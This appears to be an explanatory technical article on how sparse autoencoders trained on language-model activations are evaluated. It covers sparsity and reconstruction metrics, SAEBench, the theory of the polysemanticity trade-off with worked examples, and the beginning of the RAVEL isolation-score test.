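# Evaluation Metrics for Sparse Autoencoder Features and What They Say About Polysemanticity

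## Sparse autoencoders, mixed features and why indirect metrics are used

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of many simple parts, only a few of which are present on any given input. Researchers hope that each part stands for one concept a person could name. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs. They are popular, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 138 studies of them in language processing alone. Judging whether an SAE has worked is harder than training one. Nobody has a list of the concepts inside a language model to check it against, so researchers use indirect scores.

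### Concepts as directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or parts of words), and at every layer it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. In Pythia-70M, a very small model used in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), this vector has 512 entries, so each activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space.

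Most work on SAEs assumes the linear representation hypothesis, under which each concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each scaled by the concept's strength. The activation for a French court ruling would be roughly a "French" vector plus a "legal text" vector. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites word embeddings as evidence, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen".

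Concepts often don't have their own neurons (single entries in the list). Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and another in a vision model that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

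The leading explanation is superposition, which means that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a network stores two concepts in one number, the first as +1 and the second as −1. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, then recovers the first concept from the number and the second from its negative. This fails only when both concepts are present, because they cancel and both look absent. If each concept appears independently on 1% of inputs, both appear together on one input in 10,000.

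Elhage and colleagues showed that small trained networks do learn arrangements of this kind. They trained a network to store five artificial concepts in two dimensions. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Large models have room for far more concepts. A space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Concepts stored this way interfere with each other, so one active concept looks like slight activity in its neighbours.

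Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if the directions for two concepts are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are no more concepts than neurons. In either case, individual neurons are the wrong unit to study, and researchers have to find the directions that represent the concepts.

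### From activation to latents and back

An SAE is a way of finding them from activations alone, without labels. In the notation of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, the basic version takes an activation $x$ and computes

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D .$$

The first step is the encoder. It produces the vector $h$, with one entry for each learned unit, or latent, and the ReLU sets many entries to zero. The second step is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's value by that latent's decoder direction (a column of $W_D$, of length one) and adds the results into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

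$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1 ,$$

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty, of strength $\lambda$, on the sum of the latent values. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied an SAE to a one-layer language model, and Anthropic's abstract of that work reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. The literature often uses "feature" both for the learned unit and for the concept. The word "latent" keeps them apart, which matters because whether a latent matches a concept is the thing in doubt.

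As a made-up example of the steps, suppose activations have two dimensions, the first for "French" and the second for "legal text", and a French court ruling gives $x = (1.0, 1.5)$. The SAE has three latents with decoder directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same directions, with biases −1.2, −1.6 and 0, and the decoder bias is zero.

1. Before the ReLU, the encoder gives 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2 for the first latent, 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 for the second, and 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.8 for the third.
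2. The ReLU turns these into $h = (0, 0, 1.8)$, so one latent is active.
3. The decoder returns 1.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.08, 1.44). The squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01.

With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19. An encoder that instead activates the "French" latent at 1.0 and the "legal text" latent at 1.5 reconstructs the input perfectly, but its penalty, and therefore its loss, is 0.25. The latent that mixes the two concepts gives a lower loss than the two clean ones. This example uses convenient numbers, and on other data the clean pair would have the lower loss, but the training objective has no term for concepts.

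SAE designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents may be active. Five come up repeatedly in work on metrics:

- ReLU SAEs use the equations above. The penalty has a side effect, which is that it shrinks the values of the latents that do fire. In the example, lowering the third latent from 1.8 to 1.75 adds 0.0025 to the error and saves 0.005 in penalty.
- TopK SAEs keep the *k* largest encoder outputs on each input and set the rest to zero, so the number of active latents is a setting.
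- BatchTopK SAEs keep the largest *Bk* outputs across a batch of *B* inputs. As *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains, complex inputs can then use more latents and simple ones fewer. After training, a single fixed threshold replaces the batch rule; otherwise, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, an input's latents would depend on whatever else was in the batch.
- JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent, pass values above it unchanged and set the others to zero.
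- Matryoshka SAEs select latents as BatchTopK does, but also require nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, which favours general concepts in the smallest subset.

### L0, distortion and loss recovered

Nearly every paper on SAEs reports L0 and distortion. L0 is the average number of latents active on an input (1 in the example). Distortion is the mean squared error between the activation and its reconstruction, though some papers report it as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) calls L0 the rate, a term from data compression. In its analogy, a sender transmits only the latent values and a receiver runs the decoder to reconstruct the activation. The rate measures how much the sender transmits, and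 the distortion measures the error in the receiver's reconstruction.

Loss recovered measures the damage to the language model instead. The researcher replaces the activation with its reconstruction, lets the model carry on, and records its cross-entropy loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. The score is

$$\frac{H^{*} - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0},$$

where $H^{*}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, $H_{\text{orig}}$ the loss of the untouched model, and $H_0$ the loss when the whole activation is set to zero. If those are 2.4, 2.0 and 10.0, the score is 0.95. The choice of baseline matters more than one might expect. Some researchers substitute the average activation for zero, which usually harms the model less. If the baseline loss were then 6.0, the same SAE would score 0.90, so results from papers with different baselines are not comparable.

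These numbers take little compute, need no labels and are precise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of one widely used set of metrics, found that none came close to mean squared error in stability or in how clearly it separated one SAE from another. These advantages help explain why papers proposing a new SAE design have relied on them.

Sparsity and reconstruction metrics do not show whether an SAE's latents are interpretable. Karvonen and colleagues give an extreme example in which an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and offer no insight into the model. It could work as a lookup table, with a separate latent pointing at each activation that ever occurs and exactly one latent firing each time. It would have the lowest L0 possible for an active SAE, zero distortion and a loss recovered of 1, but a person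 reading the latents would learn nothing about what different inputs have in common.

The gap also appears in real, finite SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test that used activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions and SAEs with 3,200 latents. Two of the SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The same survey describes an ordinary SAE, trained on a language model's activations, that used 593 latents around one direction with very high variance. Disturbing that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. Squared error weights a direction by how much the activations vary along it, which can be a poor guide to how much the model uses it.

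Karvonen and colleagues regard a good balance of sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient", which seems right. An SAE that reconstructs badly has left out part of what the model represents, whatever its latents look like.

### Probes, zero ablation and rank correlation

Researchers use labelled examples to test for concepts more directly. A probe is a linear classifier trained on such examples. Given activations from texts marked as French or not French, it learns a weighted sum of the entries that separates the two groups. Probes can also be trained on latents. High accuracy shows that the concept is available in the vector, but not that the model uses it, since probes can pick out a good deal even in networks with random, untrained weights. A low score can also mislead. In the example of two concepts stored in one number, the best linear prediction captures only half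 the variance of each concept, however rare they are, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

The other basic tool is zero ablation, in which the researcher sets chosen latents to zero, decodes the rest and observes what changes in the model's output or a probe's accuracy. This can expose a mixed latent. In the court-ruling example, ablating the third latent removes "French" and "legal text" together, which would lower the accuracy of a probe for either concept. Ablation can also confirm that a latent is clean. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that fires mostly on apostrophes, and ablating it reduced the model's prediction of a following "s" more than any other prediction.

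Replacing an activation with an edited SAE reconstruction introduces the SAE's reconstruction error along with the edit, which affects the results. Researchers therefore often add the original error back, so that only the chosen latents' contribution changes.

Comparing metrics calls for a measure of agreement between scores on different scales. Spearman rank correlation ignores the scales and uses only the order. Rank the SAEs by each metric, take the difference $d$ between each SAE's two ranks, and, if there are no ties among $n$ SAEs, compute

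$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)} .$$

Identical rankings give +1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values near 0. If two metrics rank four SAEs in the same order except that the top two are swapped, then $\sum d^2 = 2$ and $\rho = 0.8$.

### SAEBench

Most of the evidence on how these metrics behave comes from SAEBench, a suite that Karvonen and colleagues first released in December 2024 and released in full in 2025. According to its published abstract, it includes eight metrics and over 200 SAEs of seven designs: the five above, a Gated design that separates whether a feature fires from how strongly it fires, and a variant called P-anneal. The metrics fall into four groups.

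| Group | Metric | What the score reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | How well a few latents predict a labelled concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | How far specific latents take over a general latent's job |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | How well a language model predicts a latent's firing from a written description |
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How much of the model's performance survives reconstruction |
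| Feature disentanglement | RAVEL, which includes the isolation score | Whether an edit changes one attribute and spares the others |
| Feature disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one class's latents harms only that class's probe |
| Feature disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablation can rid a biased probe of an unwanted cue |
| Feature disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes knowledge of biology and little else |

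Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on activations from Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The activations came from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at layer 12 of Gemma and layer 8 of Pythia. For each design they trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents (4k, 16k and 65k), aiming at L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs that control sparsity through a penalty can miss those targets somewhat. They kept everything else fixed, including the order of the 500 million training tokens, so a difference in score should come from the design, the width or the sparsity. They varied L0 because many of the metrics change strongly with sparsity, and an SAE can score better than another merely because more of its latents are active.

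The metrics that rely on labelled concepts showed quite different patterns on Pythia than on Gemma. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents concepts like professions and spelling only weakly, and they base their main comparisons on Gemma. They also found that better sparsity and reconstruction did not reliably lead to better scores on the other metrics. They did not combine the eight metrics into a single score because any weighting would be arbitrary.

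Anyone who wants the SAE with the cleanest latents therefore has eight scores and no rule for choosing among them. Before choosing, they need to know what each metric measures, given how it is computed, whether its score gets worse as latents become more polysemantic, and whether the metrics agree on which SAEs are better.

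## Polysemanticity and its trade-off with sparsity and reconstruction

Judging whether a metric tracks polysemanticity requires a definition of polysemanticity that does not depend on the metric. In May 2026, Mencattini and colleagues proposed one for artificial data, where the researcher knows the true concepts. They used it to work out when an SAE that mixes concepts reconstructs better, or with fewer active latents, than one that keeps them separate.

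### A measure for known concepts

In their setting each activation is a plain sum of concept directions. Concept $\ell$ has direction $v_\ell$, and $c_\ell$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, so $x = \sum_\ell c_\ell v_\ell$. For an SAE with $m$ latents and decoder directions $d_1, \dots, d_m$, the polysemanticity is

$$P = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left( 1 - \max_\ell \cos^2(d_i, v_\ell) \right).$$

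$P$ is the average over all latents of $1 - \cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between a latent's decoder direction and the closest true concept.

With two orthogonal concepts and two latents, $P = 0$ if each latent points along its own concept, because both squared cosines are 1. If one latent instead points halfway between the concepts, its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the square is 0.5, so it contributes $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The other latent still contributes 0, so the average is $P = 0.25$. A latent that mixes $k$ orthogonal concepts equally contributes $1 - 1/k$, which is 0.9 for ten concepts.

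$P$ measures only purity. An SAE whose latents all point along "French" has $P = 0$, even though it misses every other concept. Mencattini and colleagues intended this, because scores that match latents to true concepts one to one penalise duplicates and mixtures without distinguishing between them. $P$ also ignores signs, so a latent that points directly away from a concept counts as pure. It gives a latent that almost never fires the same weight as one that fires constantly.

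### The trade-off and its proof

Fix a class of SAEs, for example all TopK SAEs with 16,000 latents, and let $A(D_0, P_0)$ be the set of those whose distortion $D$ is at most $D_0$ and whose polysemanticity $P$ is at most $P_0$. With $R(s)$ for the rate of an SAE $s$, the rate-distortion-polysemanticity function is

$$R^{*}(D_0, P_0) = \inf_{s \in A(D_0, P_0)} R(s),$$

the lowest rate that any SAE in the class can reach while respecting both limits.

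The central theorem is that this lowest rate can only rise, or stay the same, as either limit gets stricter. The proof is short. Take two limits on polysemanticity, $P_1 \le P_2$, and leave the distortion limit alone. Every SAE that meets $P_1$ also meets $P_2$, so the SAEs allowed under $P_1$ are a subset of those allowed under $P_2$. The minimum over a larger set cannot be higher than the minimum over a subset of it. Therefore

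$$R^{*}(D_0, P_2) \le R^{*}(D_0, P_1).$$

The same argument works for two distortion limits. It also works if rate and distortion are swapped, so at a fixed rate, a stricter limit on polysemanticity cannot lower the minimum achievable distortion.

The theorem doesn't require orthogonal concepts or any other simplification, and it doesn't require anything of $P$. The inequality would still hold if we replaced $P$ with any other number computed from an SAE, even a meaningless one such as the sum of its biases. So we can learn little about concepts from the theorem alone.

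The theorem is also weaker than Mencattini and colleagues' statement that tightening one budget "forces the other two up". It allows the increase to be zero, as they acknowledge elsewhere. The theorem applies only to the best SAEs in a class. A badly trained SAE can be worse than another on all three measures, and improving it on one need not make it worse on the others.

### The extra rate

To find out how large the cost is, Mencattini and colleagues add four assumptions:

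- The concept directions are at right angles to each other and have length one.
- The SAE has no biases.
- A monosemantic SAE uses the same weights in its encoder and decoder. (They prove that this loses nothing in their setting.)
- Each latent is a sum of true concepts with weights of zero or one, so every reconstruction amounts to a set of concepts.

Assuming that concepts are at right angles rules out superposition, and requiring latents to contain only whole concepts rules out a latent that contains "French" plus a small amount of "legal text".

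Under these assumptions, if $S$ is the set of concepts present in an input and $\hat{S}$ is the set in its reconstruction, the squared error is the number of concepts that appear in one set but not the other.

Consider a monosemantic SAE that never reconstructs an absent concept and has no duplicate latents. Its error is then the number of present concepts it leaves out, $|S| - |\hat{S}|$. Each active latent supplies exactly one concept, so the number of active latents is $|\hat{S}|$. Adding the two gives $|S|$, and averaging over inputs gives

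$$D + R = \mathbb{E}\,|S| .$$

Distortion plus rate equals the expected number of active concepts, so a monosemantic SAE can lower its distortion only by raising its rate by the same amount.

A latent that stands for two concepts can beat this exchange rate, because when both are present it removes two units of error for one unit of rate. Suppose the best SAE of any kind at rate $k$ has distortion $D_\infty$, and no monosemantic SAE reaches $D_\infty$ at that rate. To reach $D_\infty$, a monosemantic SAE needs a rate of at least $\mathbb{E}|S| - D_\infty$. The exact bound is often slightly higher, because monosemantic SAEs can only achieve certain separate distortion values. Replacing $D_\infty$ with the largest achievable value that does not exceed it gives the exact bound. These separate values also make the plot of rate against distortion for monosemantic SAEs a staircase.

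The theorem assumes that monosemanticity carries a penalty and gives the size of that penalty. It applies only if the class contains a monosemantic SAE with low enough distortion. With too few latents, there may be no such SAE, whatever the rate.

### Three concepts and two latents

A small example shows where the advantage of mixing comes from. There are three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, and an SAE with two latents that can be active together. A monosemantic SAE uses one latent for $j$ and one for $k$. A polysemantic SAE uses one latent for $k$ and another that reconstructs $i$ and $j$ together, firing only when both are present. The probabilities below are made up, and the columns for each SAE give the number of active latents and the error.

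| Concepts present | Probability | Monosemantic: active | Monosemantic: error | Merged: active | Merged: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $i$ | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $j$ | 0.10 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $k$ | 0.30 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $i, j$ | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $j, k$ | 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $i, k$ | 0.00 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $i, j, k$ | 0.05 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
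| **Average** | | **0.85** | **0.35** | **0.70** | **0.20** |

Concept $i$ is present on 35% of inputs, $j$ on 45% and $k$ on 40%, so a monosemantic SAE with two latents does best by leaving out $i$. Its distortion of 0.35 and rate of 0.85 add up to 1.20, the expected number of active concepts. The merged SAE does better on both measures, with a distortion of 0.20 and a rate of 0.70, and its polysemanticity is 0.25.

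A monosemantic SAE needs three latents to match a distortion of 0.20, and by the identity its rate must then be at least 1.20 − 0.20 = 1.00, compared with 0.70 for the merged SAE.

Mencattini and colleagues derive the general condition for this comparison. Writing $p_{ij}$ for the probability that $i$ and $j$ are present and $k$ is not, and so on, merging gives the lower distortion exactly when

$$p_{ij} + p_{ijk} > p_j + p_{jk} .$$

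The left side is the probability that $j$ occurs with $i$, and the right side is the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$. So the condition holds exactly when $i$ is present on more than half of the inputs that contain $j$. In the example, $i$ is present on two thirds of them.

Mencattini and colleagues also trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with 20 concepts in 6 dimensions and about 0.6 concepts active per sample. They varied the number of active latents from 1 to 8 and the strength of an added penalty on polysemanticity from 0 to 100, using 7 random seeds. Lower polysemanticity came with higher distortion at a given limit on rate, and with a higher rate at a given limit on distortion. The strictly monosemantic SAEs followed the predicted staircase.

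The direction of these results is a weak test, because the best SAE under a stricter limit can never beat the best one under a looser limit, either in a finite sweep or in the theorem. The sweep does show that a stricter limit made the best trained SAE worse, and that this happened outside the toy assumptions, since 20 directions cannot all be at right angles in 6 dimensions. Because the directions overlap, however, the sweep doesn't isolate the cause. Overlapping concepts interfere with each other even when they rarely occur together, and some of the mixing may come from that interference.

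### Correlation or joint occurrence

A year earlier, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) described the same kind of mixing in *Feature Hedging* and attributed it to correlation between concepts. Feature hedging happens when an SAE has too few latents for all the concepts. A latent that should stand for one concept takes on part of a correlated concept that has no latent of its own, because this lowers the reconstruction error.

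Their simplest experiments used two orthogonal concepts in 50 dimensions and an SAE with a single latent. The main concept was present on 25% of inputs. They varied how often the other concept appeared with it and without it:

| Relation between the concepts | Other concept, when the main one is present | Other concept, when the main one is absent | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 20% | The main concept only |
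| Hierarchical | 20% | 0% | The main concept plus some of the other |
| Positively correlated | 20% | 10% | The same, unless the sparsity penalty was high |
| Negatively correlated | 10% | 20% | The main concept minus some of the other |

In the hierarchical and negatively correlated cases, a stronger sparsity penalty did not reduce the mixing. This kind of mixing doesn't make the latent fire more often, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

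Squared error explains the result. Suppose the main concept occurs alone on 30% of inputs and with the other concept on 10%, one of the cases for which Chanin and colleagues plot the loss. A latent that points exactly along the main concept has an expected error of 0.10, because it misses the other concept when it is present. Tilting the latent about 17 degrees towards the other concept adds a small error on the 30% of inputs but greatly reduces the error on the 10%, so the expected error falls to about 0.07.

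Mencattini and colleagues argue that correlation is at best a proxy for the real cause, which is how often concepts occur together. Within their model, their condition for merging supports this. If $i$ and $j$ are each present on 60% of inputs and $k$ on 70%, all independently, the correlations are zero. But $i$ accompanies $j$ more than half the time, and merging $i$ and $j$ lowers the distortion from 0.60 to 0.48. Conversely, if $i$ and $j$ are each present on 1% of inputs, and $i$ is present on 40% of those that contain $j$, the two are correlated, since $i$ appears with $j$ at 40 times its usual frequency. Yet merging them does not lower the distortion.

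However, independent concepts did not mix in the experiments of Chanin and colleagues. The decoder bias is a likely reason for the disagreement. Their SAEs had a decoder bias that learned the direction of the missing concept at a strength of 0.2, equal to the probability of that concept. The reconstruction therefore already contained the average amount of the missing concept on every input. The latent only had to add the difference between how often the concept appears when the latent fires and how often it appears otherwise. This difference is zero for independent concepts and negative for negatively correlated ones, which matches the table. Mencattini and colleagues set the biases to zero, so in their model the latent has to supply the whole amount, and mixing depends on the raw frequency with which the concepts occur together.

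Correlation is probably the better guide to practical SAEs, since they have biases. The dispute matters less for rare concepts, because a concept present on 1% of inputs can accompany another more than half the time only if the two are strongly correlated. The one-half threshold depends on the assumption that a latent contains either all of a concept or none of it. In the hierarchical experiment, co-occurrence 20% of the time was enough to produce a partial mixture.

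To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continued training it, alongside an unextended copy that saw the same text. If an old latent had been carrying part of a concept that now had its own latent, the old latent should lose that part. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, minus the movement expected along random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, they tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, and the measure was far higher at widths of 4,096 and below than at larger widths, but it never reached zero. In one case, the new latent responded to stylesheet scripts in web pages, and the old latent that changed the most responded to the HTML attribute "rel", which is mainly used to link such scripts.

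### When L0 is too low

An SAE with enough latents can still mix concepts if too few latents can be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 orthogonal concepts in 100 dimensions, with an average of 11 concepts active per input. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three values of L0. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered every concept. At an L0 of 5, every latent contained parts of correlated concepts. At an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed concepts, though many latents were still correct.

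They then took an SAE with exactly the right directions and restricted it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, against 2.73 for the SAE trained at that L0, so monosemanticity added roughly 2.15 to the error. The trade-off depends heavily on the L0 limit, and at an L0 of 11 it disappeared because training found the monosemantic solution.

This is a serious problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the lower curve. At any L0 below 11, the plot would rank the correct SAE below a mixed one.

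Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that, for SAEs without biases, training moves away from the pure solution when L0 is too low. Suppose concepts A and B are both present, but B's latent is not among those kept active. Tilting A's latent towards B by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the error on such inputs in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and increases it on all other inputs at most in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. For small enough $\varepsilon$ the reduction outweighs the increase, so the pure solution is not even a local minimum.

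The proof requires only that A and B sometimes occur together, but mixing in the experiments again seems to depend more on correlation. In a smaller model with five concepts and an L0 of 1.8, where the correct value was 2, uncorrelated concepts did not mix, and negatively correlated ones mixed with a minus sign. The proof cannot explain the minus sign, because the gain it describes always comes from a tilt towards B.

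Nobody knows the correct L0 for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, because latents that mix in the same feature should have similar directions. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy at detecting labelled concepts from a few latents peaked around the same L0. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and four of the six L0 targets in SAEBench are below 200.

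An L0 of 200 is only a rough guide. In one Gemma layer, the average stayed nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. The right L0 is also lower for narrower SAEs. A single L0 may not suit every latent, since some Gemma latents appeared purer at 750 than at 200 while others appeared more mixed.

### Counting bits instead of active latents

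The results so far measure the length of an explanation by the number of active latents. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue for counting bits. A sender who transmits an activation through an SAE must say how strongly each active latent fires, and also which latents they are. With $B$ bits for each strength and $m$ latents to choose from, the description length is at most about

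$$L_0 \, (B + \log_2 m).$$

Because of the term $\log_2 m$, extra width adds to the description length. For an open SAE on GPT-2 with an L0 of 65 and 25,000 latents, and with 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation directly takes 5,376 bits. A lookup table with one latent for each possible 128-token input is the opposite extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but they multiply the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but its margin over the lookup table is much smaller than the reported figure implies, and its reconstruction, unlike the other two, isn't exact.

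Adding a latent that mixes two concepts can lower L0 while increasing description length, the number of bits needed to report the latents' states. Suppose an SAE has one latent for concept A and another for concept B, and it gains a third for "A and B together". The separate latents now fire only when their concept appears alone. L0 always falls, because an input with both concepts now activates one latent instead of two. The description may get longer, because it has to include the state of the additional latent.

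If each concept is present independently on 10% of inputs, the combined latent lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the number of bits needed to report which latents are active from 0.938 to 0.954. If the concepts instead occur together on 8% of inputs, the number of bits falls to 0.685. Minimizing description length would therefore rule out the combined latent in the first case but not in the second. It prevents some of the mixing that L0 encourages, but it does not favour monosemanticity as such.

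Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Latents in the very sparse, wide SAEs looked like whole digits, and latents in the dense, narrow ones looked like small fragments. An SAE in between gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that several digits share. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the method can't be used to choose an L0 for an SAE of a given width, because it needs candidates with nearly equal error, and error changes with L0.

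### Is polysemanticity a data problem?

Mencattini and colleagues conclude that polysemanticity is a problem of the data. The strong version of their claim is that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training distribution, "not the architecture or the optimizer". The evidence supports the milder version in their closing summary, which calls for work on architectures, optimisation and data together.

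The theorem can't show the strong version, because the theorem compares SAEs within a fixed class, and changing the architecture changes the class. In the three-concept example, a third latent allows a monosemantic SAE to reach zero distortion, and every three-latent SAE that reaches it is monosemantic. Chanin and colleagues likewise found in training that an SAE with two latents for its two correlated concepts recovered both exactly, on data with the same correlations that had caused mixing with one latent.

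Wider SAEs can still learn mixed latents, though. If the example gains a fourth latent that writes $i$ and $j$ together, and the separate latents for $i$ and $j$ fire only when one concept appears without the other, distortion stays at zero and the rate falls from 1.20 to 0.90. An objective that rewards a low rate therefore still favours a mixed latent. A hierarchy of concepts causes a related problem in wide SAEs called feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. The hedging measured in Gemma also persisted at 65,536 latents.

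Training can also produce mixed latents that reconstruct the data worse than pure ones would. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two latents and two concepts that almost never occur together. One latent fires for both concepts and reconstructs a half-and-half mixture each time, while the other never fires. The error is well above zero, although a pure solution with zero error exists. Small changes to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, bring no improvement, so training can get stuck there. Joint occurrence cannot explain this mixture, and an SAE that escapes it improves in both purity and reconstruction.

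Tang and colleagues also show that low reconstruction error does not guarantee that an SAE has found the true concepts. With enough latents, some solutions have zero or nearly zero error but contain none of the true directions. They propose feature anchoring, which ties some learned directions to directions known in advance, and report much better recovery of true concepts on synthetic data. Two other theoretical papers give conditions for recovering the true concepts. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that standard SAEs recover them only if they are extremely sparse, and proposes a reweighted loss for other cases. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) presents a training algorithm that adapts the biases, and proves that it recovers all the concepts under a particular statistical model of the data.

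There is evidence from language models too. The nested subsets of a Matryoshka SAE reduce absorption but make hedging worse, since each subset is in effect a narrow SAE. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller subsets less weight in the loss. On Gemma-2-2B, with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 40, an SAE that weighted each subset about 0.75 times as much as the next larger one scored better than both a standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on targeted probe perturbation, sparse probing and feature splitting. The three SAEs were trained on the same data and differed only in their objective. But no single weighting can remove all the mixing. In a toy model where three specific concepts had different frequencies, the best compromise left some hedging in one and some absorption in another.

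Other researchers penalise mixing more directly. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains a second SAE alongside the main one and penalises decoder directions that can be rebuilt from a few simpler parts. It reports that latents became less blended, judged by how often pairs fire together and by automated interpretability scores. *C²R* (2026) adds a penalty on redundant latents, and its gains add to those of an earlier method that pushes decoder directions apart. If the starting SAEs were already the best in their class, the theorem implies that any gain in purity would worsen rate or distortion, or at best leave both unchanged. If they were stuck in poor solutions like the one Tang and colleagues describe, a better objective could improve all three.

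Changing the data is the least tested of these options. Mencattini and colleagues did not train an SAE on text altered to separate concepts that usually occur together. Comparing such an SAE with an ordinary one would also require care, because rate and distortion are averages over the data. An SAE could have a lower rate on the altered text merely because that text contains fewer concepts, so a fair comparison would have to measure both SAEs on the same ordinary text.

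## The isolation score: changing one fact while leaving others alone

Nobody can compute $P$ for a real language model, but researchers can edit an SAE's latents and see whether one of the model's answers changes while the others stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a test on this idea in *RAVEL* (Resolving Attribute-Value Entanglements in Language Models).

In the usual example, the researcher copies some of the latent values that the SAE computes for "Tokyo" into the latents for "Paris". If the SAE keeps country and language in separate latents, copying the right ones makes the model say Paris is in Japan while it still completes "People in Paris speak" with "French". If a single latent encodes both facts, copying it changes both answers. The isolation score measures how well the edit preserves the other answers.

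### How SAEBench runs the test

The original dataset has five types of entity, including verbs and occupations. Karvonen and colleagues use two of them in SAEBench, with three attributes each: country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for Nobel Prize winners. The test has five steps:

1. The model completes all the dataset's prompts about these entities, such as "Paris is in the country of". Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which it is most accurate, since an edit can't reveal where the model stores a fact it doesn't know.
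2. The SAE encodes the activation at the entity's last token, once in a prompt about Paris and once in a prompt about Tokyo. The last token is the usual choice because it tends to gather information about the whole name.
3. For each attribute, training selects a set of latents to copy, called a mask.
4. The decoder turns the edited latents into an activation, which replaces the original at that token, and the model completes the prompt.
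5. A separate set of 3,000 examples provides the scores.

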